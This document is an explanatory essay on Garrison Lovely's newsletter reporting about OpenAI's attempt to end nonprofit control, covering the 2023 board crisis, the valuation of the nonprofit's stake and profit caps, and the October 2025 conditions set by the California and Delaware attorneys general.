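# Garrison Lovely's reporting on OpenAI's attempt to end nonprofit control

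## OpenAI's nonprofit, the 2023 board crisis and Lovely's series

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., with the legal status of a charity. It later built a business that the nonprofit's board had the legal power to run. In 2024 OpenAI's leaders made a plan to end that arrangement. After months of opposition, they announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. They completed a restructuring on 28 October 2025, on terms that critics still disputed. By then the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the elected officials who supervise charities in their states, had agreed, with conditions, not to block it.

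Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist based in Brooklyn, wrote seven articles about OpenAI's restructuring for his newsletter, *Obsolete*. He argued that the public was losing an unusual legal safeguard and a claim on what might become an enormous fortune. In the last article, he pointed out that the two attorneys general could have stopped the restructuring and chose not to. His case depends on what the nonprofit's stake was worth, what its "control" of the business meant in practice, and who could hold the nonprofit to its purpose.

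### A charity with a company beneath it

The founders meant the nonprofit to be a research laboratory and a counterweight to commercial developers such as Google DeepMind. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's Charter, the company's statement of principles, defines AGI as a system that acts largely on its own and outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In a charity, such a mission is the charitable purpose, which the organisation's assets must legally serve and which directors can change only in exceptional circumstances.

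By 2019 OpenAI's executives had concluded that they could not raise enough capital as a nonprofit to compete at the frontier of the field, so they created a for-profit company under the nonprofit. Investors' profits were capped at up to 100 times the sum invested, and everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI promised that all investors and employees would sign agreements putting the Charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake", a
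 promise Lovely quoted in Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* (2025). The company's operating agreement also ranked the mission above any obligation to make a profit. According to The Fletcher School at Tufts University, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024 and still had no seat on the nonprofit's board.

Directors of any corporation owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for those they serve. At an ordinary company that mostly means the shareholders, but the OpenAI nonprofit's board owed its duty to humanity. This lets a director defend a decision that is good for safety and bad for revenue, though Lovely allowed that the phrase may sound silly. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress that the duty to humanity was one of the company's safeguards, along with the nonprofit's control, the profit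 caps, a board with a majority of independent directors who held no equity, and the reservation of AGI for the nonprofit to govern. The board also had the right to decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, at which point the company would no longer have to share its technology with Microsoft.

Under the late 2024 plan, the business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. The nonprofit would give up control of the business in exchange for a large sum, probably in shares, to spend on charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued in court filings that its existing structure made it harder to attract investment and talent. A spokesperson told Fortune in April 2025 that "our nonprofit will be strengthened" and that any change would serve the broader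 public. But Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, told Lovely for Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots* (2025) that OpenAI intended to turn the nonprofit into "a typical corporate foundation" and so abandon its original purpose.

### The five days in November 2023

The board had publicly used its power over the business once, in November 2023, when it fired Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Everyone in the later dispute referred back to the firing. The board gave almost no detail at the time. Some emerged later in the press, and much emerged in sworn testimony when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder who sat on the board, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote, as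 Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* recounts. He had also compiled a dossier with screenshots at the independent directors' request. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review, as Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

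After the board fired Altman, Microsoft offered him and his colleagues jobs, and about 90 percent of OpenAI's employees signed a letter backing his return and threatening to move to Microsoft. Altman was back in under five days. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who had voted against him, later told the court that the board reversed course once Microsoft worked to restore the status quo and the staff sided with Altman. She and Helen Toner left the board.

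After a board with no duty to them removed the chief executive, investors reportedly began to demand an end to the nonprofit's control. The $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless the company converted to a more conventional form. At the trial, Altman called the firing an "incredible betrayal" (Quartz, 2026), and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the board's handling of it had looked to him like "amateur city" (Lopatto, 2026). The reversal of the firing was useful to Musk's side because it suggested that the nonprofit had lost control of the business long before anyone proposed to end that control formally.

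In April 2025, Lovely described Altman's firing as a potent reminder to investors that the board was, at least formally, in charge and owed them nothing. Two months earlier, in Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI for $100 Billion?*, he had written that the profit motive "blew through the nonprofit's guardrails" when the board took Altman back. Both are fair descriptions of that week, since the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but not the practical power to keep him out.

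They pull against each other all the same when it comes to judging the restructuring. If the board could not make its most important decision stick for a week, then the public had less to lose than the legal documents imply. Lovely came close to granting this in October 2025, when he wrote that OpenAI's scandals under nominal nonprofit control showed the limits of relying on corporate governance alone. On the other side stands the conduct of the investors. People do not usually attach conditions to billions of dollars in order to get rid of a formality. (They wanted the profit caps gone too, so their demands are an imperfect measure of how much they feared the board.)

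People inside OpenAI understood the directors' job very differently. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, reportedly told Toner shortly after the vote that she had violated her duties by firing Altman. Lovely, who took the story from earlier press reports, responded that Toner's duty was to humanity, not to shareholders. That answers the complaint if Kwon was thinking of the shareholders' money, but it is a weaker answer if he meant that OpenAI's collapse would itself damage the mission by leaving AGI to people who cared less about safety. A director with a duty to humanity would have to weigh that risk too, and some of the staff who signed the letter seem to have reasoned this way.

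### Why the employees signed

The employees' motives for backing Altman came into dispute in May 2025. A coalition of California nonprofits had suggested that the staff supported him because of their "financial stakes". OpenAI's lawyers, writing to California's attorney general, called this an outrageous claim with "zero support". Lovely asked a former employee who had signed the employees' letter about the denial. Lovely (2025), *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, quotes the reply: "That's bullshit and a blatant lie". The former employee said that a tender offer, an organised sale in which employees could sell their shares to outside investors, was under way: "People had millions of dollars on the line, myself included." Colleagues had discussed the effect on the sale at length, on the messaging service Slack and in person.

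One anonymous witness is enough to refute the phrase "zero support", since a signatory with first-hand knowledge and money at stake is some support. Others can also check the claim about the sale, and the trial bore it out. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) notes that the firing came at the same time as a tender offer to employees. The witness cannot establish how many of the signatories were influenced by money, or how strongly. The lawyers had made their own task easier by denying that the letter was a cash grab "motivated solely" by money, which is a stronger claim than the coalition needed.

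According to the former employee, many colleagues "didn't really trust Sam even back then" and signed because they thought the company would otherwise die, not simply for money. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified to a similar motive. In a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms, she told the jury that she signed only because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She understood Altman's return to be "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate".

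Campbell is one person too, and not a typical one, since she belonged to the safety staff and Musk's lawyers called her as a witness. But the two accounts come from people with different reasons for speaking, and they agree that a signature on the letter was poor evidence of confidence in Altman. There was also some campaigning. McCauley said in her deposition, according to Piedmont Exedra, that directors had heard reports of Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, telephoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup." Employees probably signed out of a mixture of money, fear for the company and loyalty, but nobody has measured how much each mattered. Lovely's aside in April that the employees' "ability to sell billions in equity hung in the balance" is accurate about the stakes but doesn't show how much the money influenced them.

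### The reporter and the seven articles

Before the series Lovely was best known for magazine work, including cover stories on the consulting firm McKinsey for *The Nation* and on AI and human survival for *Jacobin*. Lovely, in *Reporting on OpenAI's restructuring*, the newsletter's index page, collects the seven articles, all from 2025:

- 10 February: Musk's offer of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and what it did to the control premium, the extra price a buyer pays for control of a company beyond the price of its shares.
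- 6 March: a federal judge's refusal to halt the restructuring before trial. Musk's standing, his right to bring the claim at all, was in doubt, but legal experts saw trouble ahead for OpenAI.
- 17 April: the objections of former employees, legal scholars and leaders of California charities.
- 23 April: a letter from more than 30 signatories, three Nobel laureates among them, asking both attorneys general to intervene.
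- 5 May: OpenAI's announcement that the nonprofit would stay in control, with four predictions of what would follow.
- 17 May: the lawyers' letter to California's attorney general.
- 28 October: the attorneys general's conditional approval, and a check of the May predictions.

Much of the series relies on documents that Lovely obtained before other reporters or published himself. He had the 25-page April letter before its release. He named Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition that the lawyers' letter attacked, as the person who forwarded him that letter. In October he obtained and posted the new PBC's charter. To interpret the law he relied mainly on Chan Loui and her UCLA colleague Michael Dorff, both sceptical of the restructuring, and for an inside view he used former employees, some of them unnamed. He took many facts, such as the investors' demands and the terms of the funding rounds,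 from *The Wall Street Journal*, Bloomberg and other outlets, and usually marked them as reported. OpenAI did not answer his requests for comment on most of the articles, so readers get its side mainly from its announcements and legal papers. Lovely states his own opinions openly, calling the company's approach to the coalition "two-faced", and readers have to separate the contents of a document from his interpretation of it.

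Lovely also had ties to the plan's opponents. During the series he was a Reporter in Residence at the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that also funds the advocacy group Encode. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position, and its political director was one of the April letter's three main authors. Another of the three, Page Hedley, had recently left Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker for which Lovely had worked as a media consultant in 2022. Lovely disclosed these ties in his article on the April letter, and had also disclosed the Omidyar one in his February article. His 17 May article quotes the same campaign at length without repeating the disclosures. The ties do not cast doubt on the documents he reported on. They matter more for his choice of whom to quote, which heavily favoured opponents of the plan.

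An earlier article by Lovely in *The Nation*, published on 15 August 2024, covered SB 1047, a California bill to require safety measures from developers of the most powerful and expensive AI models, and the industry's campaign against it. Lovely described it this way in a companion post, Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* (2024). The article did not deal with the restructuring. The Nation's author page, *Garrison Lovely*, listed only that article and the McKinsey story as of December 2025.

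OR Books published Lovely's book *Obsolete*, which shares its name with his newsletter, on 29 September 2026. It covers the AI industry's drive to replace people and the ways to stop it, a much wider subject than OpenAI's legal form. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) describes a book that treats human obsolescence as a problem of political economy. The newsletter listed no further article on the restructuring between 28 October 2025 and the book's release, and so no correction or second version of his account appeared there. Lovely continued to report on the company in the same manner, and in October 2026 he published Lovely (2026), *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, a Semafor exclusive based on internal Slack messages.

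## What the nonprofit's stake was worth

Before the restructuring, the nonprofit's two main assets were control of the company and a right to all profit above the investors' caps. Neither had a market price, but OpenAI still had to value them, because a charity may not sell its assets for less than they are worth, and directors who accept too little can face a claim that they breached their duty.

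### How a profit cap divides the money

Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, a blogger's guide to the plan, gives the example of an investor who put in $1 million and could take out at most $100 million. If that investor's share of OpenAI's profits came to $60 million, the investor would keep all of it and the nonprofit would get nothing. At $500 million, the investor would keep $100 million and the nonprofit would get $400 million. At $10 billion, the nonprofit would get 99 percent.

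The nonprofit's right to profits above the caps was worth nothing unless OpenAI's profits exceeded them, and worth most of the company if profits went far beyond them. Shares, by contrast, pay their owner the same fraction of profits whatever the total. Much of the disagreement about what the nonprofit lost is about how large profits had to be before the caps took effect, and how likely OpenAI was to reach that level.

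### From $37.5 billion to $130 billion

The Information reported in October 2024 that OpenAI planned to give the nonprofit at least 25 percent of the new company, a stake then worth $37.5 billion. In late January 2025 the Financial Times reported a figure of around $30 billion, but the final price was not settled. Lovely, who covered both reports in Obsolete, wrote that many experts he had spoken to thought this drastically undervalued what the nonprofit was giving up.

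The nonprofit was to be paid in shares of a new company that owned nothing yet. Astral Codex Ten explains why this need not be a trick. Suppose OpenAI is worth $30 billion under the nonprofit's control and $100 billion without it. The new company offers the nonprofit 40 percent of its shares, which will be worth $40 billion once the deal is done. The nonprofit gains $10 billion, and the other owners hold $60 billion. Any price between $30 billion and $100 billion leaves both sides better off, but the arithmetic doesn't determine who should get the surplus.

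Musk's bid in February 2025 made a price near the bottom of the range harder to defend. He and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets and promised to match any higher offer. Altman refused. Lovely took the bid as an attempt to set a minimum price, since a board that rejected $97.4 billion would have to explain why it then accepted $30 billion. But Astral Codex Ten pointed out that a charity devoted to safe AI might reasonably take less money to keep Musk from controlling OpenAI. Musk also owned a competing AI company, so part of his offer may have reflected the value to him of obstructing OpenAI.

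Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the final terms gave the nonprofit 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft got 27 percent, and employees and other investors hold about 47 percent. The nonprofit's stake was worth more than three times the $37.5 billion of a year earlier, but its share of the company had risen by only one percentage point. Nearly all the increase came from OpenAI's valuation, which had risen from about $150 billion to $500 billion.

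Because of a year of opposition, the nonprofit kept formal control of OpenAI, which the earlier plan would have ended. It also got a warrant, which gives it the right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price has grown more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI did not disclose how many shares the warrant covers. The Information, citing someone involved in the talks, reported that the shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI were valued at $5 trillion.

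### Pricing control

In February, Lovely tried to estimate what control alone was worth. He wrote that a control premium is typically 20 to 30 percent of a company's value and can reach 70 percent. OpenAI was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of up to $300 billion, so control might be worth from $60 billion (20 percent) to $210 billion (70 percent).

This is a rough guide at best. In an ordinary takeover, the premium is the amount the buyer pays per share above the trading price before the bid. OpenAI's shares did not trade on an exchange, and the $300 billion was what investors would pay for a company they expected to escape the nonprofit. Astral Codex Ten makes this point about the previous round, at $157 billion, arguing that the company must have been worth less than that with the nonprofit still in charge. Lovely therefore applied his percentages to a number that already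 included some of the value of removing control. The 70 percent is also an extreme case, and the typical range would give $60 billion to $90 billion.

Buyers usually pay a premium for control so that they can run a company for more profit, which the nonprofit's directors were not free to do. That restriction did not lower the price they should have asked, just as a charity that has used a city-centre plot as a garden can't sell it at the price of a garden. But the premium reflects what control is worth to a buyer, and is a poor measure of what it is worth to the mission. Michael Dorff, the UCLA law scholar, told Lovely in October 2024 that if AGI was five years away, control might be worth "almost infinite amounts of money".

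The nonprofit formally kept control, so it may not have been owed a control premium. But in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, Lovely reports that Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thinks the premium alone should have entitled the nonprofit to 20 to 40 percent of the company. That makes sense only if the nonprofit has lost most of the control it used to have.

### What the caps were worth

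In a letter accompanying OpenAI's May 2025 announcement, Altman said that the company was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". Lovely wrote in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* that this probably meant the end of the profit caps. He argued that the caps cost investors money only if OpenAI earns vast profits, yet investors had reportedly pushed to remove them. He concluded that investors must see an appreciable chance of such profits, and that the nonprofit was therefore giving up something valuable.

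Altman had given a different reason for the change. He wrote that the capped structure was complex and suited a world with one dominant AGI effort, not one with many strong companies. Lovely replied that if OpenAI no longer expected trillions in profit, the caps were irrelevant and could stay. Altman is partly right about simplicity. OpenAI's investors held an unusual hybrid of stock and bond, and a company that hopes to list on a stock exchange is better off with shares. But OpenAI could have issued ordinary shares and given the nonprofit enough of them to make up for losing the caps, so simplicity doesn't explain how much the nonprofit received.

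The first step of Lovely's argument is the weaker one because it depends on how high the caps were. The 100-times figure was a maximum. OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected lower multiples for later investors, and it appears to have done so, judging by Lovely's own numbers. In October he described a scenario in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion and Microsoft receives less than one percent. That is at most $309 billion, or about 24 times the $13 billion Microsoft had put in. Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist, estimated that the old caps went up to only about $272 billion. Mowshowitz, who cites the estimate in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, thinks it was too low even then. According to press reports, the caps were also set to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would have further delayed the nonprofit's payout.

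If the caps took effect at a few hundred billion dollars, investors had reason to fight them even if they didn't expect AGI or trillions in profit, which weakens one half of Lovely's case. But low caps strengthen the other half, because the nonprofit's claim would then begin at a level of profit that OpenAI's valuation already implied. The table, which leaves out the warrant, shows what the nonprofit would receive under each arrangement if the caps totaled $272 billion.

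| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | nothing | $26 billion |
| $300 billion | $28 billion | $78 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $30.9 trillion | $30.6 trillion | $8.0 trillion |

The two arrangements are worth the same to the nonprofit at about $368 billion. Below that the nonprofit is better off with shares, and above it with the caps. OpenAI has raised tens of billions of dollars since Levine made his estimate, and caps on the new money would raise that figure, perhaps by a lot.

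The last row is Lovely's October scenario. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, used standard economic models to estimate that AGI could be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion to the world. Under his assumptions about OpenAI's share, the company would be worth $30.9 trillion. Lovely does not state the share, though $30.9 trillion is about 2.5 percent of the lower estimate. The scenario also assumes that AGI arrives, that OpenAI keeps its share of the gains, and that someone still enforces a 2019 investment contract in a transformed world. Lovely conceded that it is tempting to dismiss the numbers as fantasy, but replied that OpenAI had created much of the fantasy itself, as when Altman said that it might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe".

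Mowshowitz calls the $30.9 trillion calculation "deeply silly", although he is harsher about the restructuring than Lovely is. Even assuming the nonprofit's new control rights were as strong as its old ones, he estimates that it lost more than $250 billion and thinks there is a case for more than $500 billion. The lower figure implies that the old claim was worth at least $380 billion, about three quarters of the company. The higher one implies at least $630 billion, more than the company's valuation, so it can be right only if investors had badly underpriced OpenAI. A week before the deal, he had argued more modestly that a fair transaction would leave the nonprofit with over half the shares. That would have been worth about $120 billion more than it received, not far from the $98 billion gap in the table's middle row. A loss of around $100 billion, less whatever the warrant is worth, is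 a defensible guess, but OpenAI has not published the terms needed to settle the question.

### Whether any price could be enough

Many of Lovely's sources thought the haggling missed the point, because money is useful to the nonprofit only as a means to its mission. One former employee told Obsolete to imagine a nonprofit in 1943 that exists to make nuclear technology benefit humanity and holds a controlling interest in the Manhattan Project, and asked how much it should sell that interest for. Dorff said he could think of no sum that would serve the nonprofit's mission better than controlling the market leader. His colleague Rose Chan Loui called the nonprofit's position "priceless". The same argument appears in the open letter of April 2025 and in a court brief by the advocacy group Encode, which cited OpenAI's own suggestion that money might lose its value after AGI.

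The argument is strong against the original plan, since general charitable work, however good, would have been a different purpose. The analogy is less convincing because it fits only if a single project determines how the technology arrives, and by 2025 OpenAI had several serious competitors. A nonprofit that controls OpenAI can slow it down but can't stop the others from overtaking it.

This led Lovely to an exception. He wrote that the nonprofit might serve its mission better as a truly independent body with $150 billion, lobbying for binding domestic and international safeguards on advanced AI. He added that if this sounded far-fetched, so should the idea that the existing board represented the public.

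The nonprofit now has the money described in this thought experiment, but it still lacks the independence. Nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board. Its wealth consists almost entirely of OpenAI shares, so a successful campaign for rules that held OpenAI back would shrink its endowment. American tax law also limits how much lobbying charities can do. Still, the exception is a significant concession in principle. If some sum in the right hands would be enough, "priceless" is not quite the right word, and the dispute is about who holds the money and what they spend it on.

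### Whether the old structure kept capital away

OpenAI's main defence was that it needed the money. It expected to burn through $115 billion by 2029. Investors in its last two rounds could also reclaim $26.6 billion if the company did not convert in time. They could take back $20 billion of the $40 billion round if it had not converted by the end of 2025, and the $6.6 billion raised in October 2024, with ten percent interest, if it had not converted within two years. OpenAI told California's attorney general in a letter that "many potential investors" in recent rounds had declined to invest because of the nonprofit structure.

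That may well be true, but it does not show that OpenAI ran short of money. Even if some investors stayed away, press reports described the October 2024 round as oversubscribed, meaning that others offered more than the company wanted to take. But these investors had a promise of conversion in their contracts, so their eagerness is poor evidence of what OpenAI could have raised under the old rules. Microsoft's $13 billion is better evidence, because Microsoft accepted a cap on its returns and no seat on the nonprofit's board.

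The refund rights were also less worrying by October 2025 than they had been in April. Mowshowitz asked why anyone who had invested at a valuation under $200 billion would want the money back when the company was worth $500 billion. The threat to withhold new money was more serious. SoftBank approved its remaining $22.5 billion only as the restructuring went through. Chan Loui suspected that OpenAI had agreed to such tight deadlines partly to hurry the attorneys general, who had no deadlines of their own. Whatever the motive, OpenAI had signed the contracts it later treated as a reason it had to restructure.

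Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, rejected the whole defence. He argued that a cap of 100 times the original investment hardly limits a company's ability to raise funds, so the real aim must be to override the duty to use AI for everyone's benefit. This assumes that new investors would get the same cap, but someone who buys in at a $300 billion valuation with a much lower cap has a real complaint. Mowshowitz's objection doesn't depend on this assumption. He grants that future investors might have to come in without caps, and asks why OpenAI also lifted the caps on money it had already received, which the need for new capital doesn't explain. The best available explanation is that earlier investors, above all Microsoft, could block the restructuring and wanted something in return for their consent.

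### The four predictions and the Foundation's spending

Lovely made four predictions in May 2025 and graded them himself in October. He was right that the profit caps would be removed and that OpenAI would not have to repay the $26.6 billion. He had also said that investors would waive repayment in return for uncapped profits, which is likely, but SoftBank's payment does not prove it. He marked his third prediction, that the nonprofit would receive tens of billions of dollars for the caps, as false because it received $130 billion. That was stricter than necessary, because the nonprofit's 26 percent stake would have been worth $78 billion at OpenAI's May valuation of $300 billion. He was about right on the deal but misjudged how fast OpenAI's valuation would rise.

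The fourth and most cynical was that the nonprofit would largely use the money to buy OpenAI services for nonprofits and governments, targeting groups that could make trouble for the company, such as California nonprofits. There was almost no spending to judge this by in October 2025, but now there is some.

The first grants went to community groups, through a $50 million programme called the People-First AI Fund. According to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, $40.5 million went to 208 organisations as unrestricted grants, and the remaining $9.5 million went to a few named groups, mostly in health. One helps poor patients get medical bills forgiven, and another looks for new uses for old drugs. A second $50 million followed in October 2026, for 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) calls the fund "product-agnostic",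 meaning grantees can use any AI tool or none.

Larger sums are going elsewhere. In March 2026 Bret Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, promised at least $1 billion over the following year for disease research, jobs, communities and what the Foundation calls AI resilience, which includes biosecurity and independent testing of models. Part of the money counts towards a $25 billion commitment from the previous autumn, which covers only disease research and AI resilience. Anna Makanju, in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, announced $100 million for a health coalition that will work with state health departments. The coalition aims to double hepatitis C cure rates in four states, using AI tools to find patients who have dropped out of care. The closest match to Lovely's prediction is a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to help cities improve public services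 with "frontier AI solutions", which include OpenAI's products.

So far the prediction is wrong on its main point. The Foundation mostly gives money, not OpenAI subscriptions, and much of it goes to medical research. Lovely was closer about the recipients, since many are local nonprofits and public agencies, but the grants reach well beyond California. Some grantees will no doubt choose ChatGPT, which would benefit the Foundation as a shareholder. The company itself has acted more as he predicted. On 4 December 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California's public servants* announced a deal that gives state and local agencies ChatGPT with no monthly fee per user and half off the price of usage.

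The prediction could still come true, because the Foundation has spent very little of what it owns. Its first tax filing since the restructuring, which the New York Times obtained, values its stake at about $167 billion on 31 December 2025. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) divides this into $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The Foundation had started that year with about $14 million on hand, and it gave away about $41 million. In the eight months to December 2026 it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing. The $1 billion is about 0.6 percent of the stake's value. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so it is exempt from the American law that requires private foundations to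 pay out roughly 5 percent of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion here.

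## What "nonprofit control" meant before and after

OpenAI said both before and after the restructuring that the nonprofit controlled the business, but the nonprofit's powers changed a great deal. Control of a company has several parts, which different bodies can hold: appointing and removing directors, owning the technology, stopping a release, and going to court if others neglect their duties. The law or a contract also determines whose interests the directors must put first.

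### Four versions of control

The nonprofit managed the capped-profit company through OpenAI GP LLC, a small entity it wholly owned. This entity had the legal power to run the business, so the nonprofit's directors could make any decision the company could make. Not For Private Gain (2025), the group of former employees, lawyers and academics behind the April open letter, pointed out that this gave the attorneys general, through the nonprofit's directors, some authority over how the company developed AGI.

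The table draws on OpenAI's announcements and on the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Where OpenAI had not stated a term, the entry gives the default under Delaware law.

| | Capped-profit company | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan | October 2025 settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of directors | Nonprofit's own board manages the company | Shareholders, the nonprofit among them | Nonprofit alone appoints and can remove | Nonprofit alone appoints; nonprofit or two thirds of shareholders can remove |
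| Whose interests come first | The mission | A balance of mission and profit | A balance of mission and profit | The mission on safety and security, a balance elsewhere |
| Technology | Company holds it under the nonprofit's management; AGI reserved for the nonprofit | PBC | PBC, with access for the nonprofit | PBC, with free access for the nonprofit |
| Power to stop a release | Nonprofit's board | PBC | PBC, whose directors the nonprofit could replace | Nonprofit's safety committee, as well as the PBC |
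| Enforcement | Attorneys general, through the nonprofit's board | Shareholders | Shareholders; attorneys general only over the nonprofit's use of its powers | Attorneys general, over the nonprofit's powers and the written conditions |

The May plan was a real improvement on December's in the choice of directors, and a small one elsewhere.

### The announcement of 5 May 2025

Bret Taylor, who chairs the nonprofit's board, announced on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. Lovely wrote in Obsolete the same day that the apparent victory might be more complicated, since OpenAI had not explained what that control would involve. Taylor had told reporters that the PBC would have its own board, appointed by the nonprofit, and that the same people would sit on both boards for now. Lovely doubted that the nonprofit's board would ever again stand up to Altman after his firing and rehiring.

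Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, called the decision "a win for the broader public", though he regretted that OpenAI had made it only under pressure. Page Hedley, who led the April letter, was less sure. He asked whether the company's commercial goals would remain legally subordinate to the mission, and who would own the technology. Hedley's questions were better than Lovely's because they could be answered from documents, whereas nobody can prove in advance how a board will behave.

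SoftBank's finance chief said on an earnings call that, from the investor's point of view, "nothing has really changed". Lovely treated this as a sign that the new plan was hollow. The remark is good evidence that the financial terms SoftBank cared about had survived, but weaker evidence about governance, since an investor might accept a nonprofit that picks directors as long as the profit caps are removed.

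### What the lawyers told California

In a 13-page letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, dated 15 May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them "at any time, for any reason" (*Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*). Bloomberg had reported days earlier that OpenAI had not yet settled the power of removal, so Lovely was right to treat it as news. His article left out another promise, that the PBC would need the nonprofit's consent to sell the company or change its mission. That right matters at least as much, because removing directors after they have sold the company would do little good.

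The lawyers also wrote that the PBC would be subject to the nonprofit's control "just as the Capped-Profit Enterprise does today". A few lines later they explained that the PBC's directors must balance the mission with the interests of shareholders and of people affected by the company's conduct. In *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, Lovely pointed out that this was a fundamental change. Directors who must weigh profit have a different duty from managers who may ignore it, and the threat of dismissal does not change that duty while they are in office.

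In a follow-up of 12 May, Not For Private Gain had taken the argument further. (Michael Dorff, one of Lovely's main legal sources, was among the signatories.) The follow-up argued that if the nonprofit dismissed a director for putting profit first, the successor would face the same facts under the same duty and might feel bound to make the same choice. This is right about the law but too pessimistic about practice, because balancing leaves directors a lot of discretion. The nonprofit can choose people who will use that discretion in favour of the mission, though it can't oblige them to.

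The lawyers wrote that the nonprofit would "enjoy access to the PBC's intellectual property and technology, personnel, and liquidity". Lovely took this to suggest that the nonprofit would no longer own or control the technology and would merely have a licence to it, much like OpenAI's commercial partners. The lawyers did not mention a licence, although the phrase "the PBC's intellectual property" implies that the PBC would own it.

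The words "no longer own" are harder to defend. According to the same letter, the nonprofit had transferred assets to the capped-profit company in 2019, and its charitable assets consisted "principally" of its stakes in that company. The nonprofit had probably given up direct ownership of most of the technology years before, and controlled the technology by managing the company that held it. In 2025 the nonprofit stood to lose its management of that company and its reserved claim on AGI.

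Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer with Not For Private Gain, told Lovely he was glad to learn of the power to hire and fire directors but called it "a far cry" from direct control of the old company. He also objected that shareholders with their own interests would replace public officials in enforcing the mission.

### The six safeguards

The April letter listed six safeguards in the capped-profit structure, most of which Altman had described to Congress in 2023. The table shows what the group found about each in May and where each stood after the October settlement.

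| Safeguard | Under the May 2025 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | No by default | Yes on safety and security, otherwise no |
| Leaders owe the purpose a duty that the attorneys general can enforce | No by default | Yes, for the nonprofit's directors |
| Caps on investors' profits | No | No |
| A board with an independent majority | Unknown | Yes, as the PBC's board judges independence |
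| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No by default | No |
| A promise to stop competing with a safety-minded project that nears AGI first, and to help it | Unknown | Yes in the Charter, but not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation |

Lovely wrote that five of the six safeguards were still at risk and that the sixth, the profit caps, would go. The count is correct, but "at risk" covers three safeguards that would lapse by default and two on which OpenAI had not stated its intentions. OpenAI had published so few details that the group assumed only what Delaware law provides. Its finding was therefore more a list of promises OpenAI had not yet put in writing than a forecast, and the group proposed wording for some of them.

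### The conditions of October 2025

California's terms are in a signed agreement, California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Those in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) are very similar. The main ones are:

- The nonprofit's board alone appoints the PBC's directors, and can remove them, for as long as the nonprofit holds a special class of share called Class N.
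- The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or weaken the rights of the Class N shares.
- On safety and security, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the nonprofit. It can require changes to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
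- The PBC must give the nonprofit the models, research and staff it reasonably needs, without charge.
- Senior PBC staff must be available to meet California's lawyers every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's strategy committee twice a year.
- The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction of its Class N rights.

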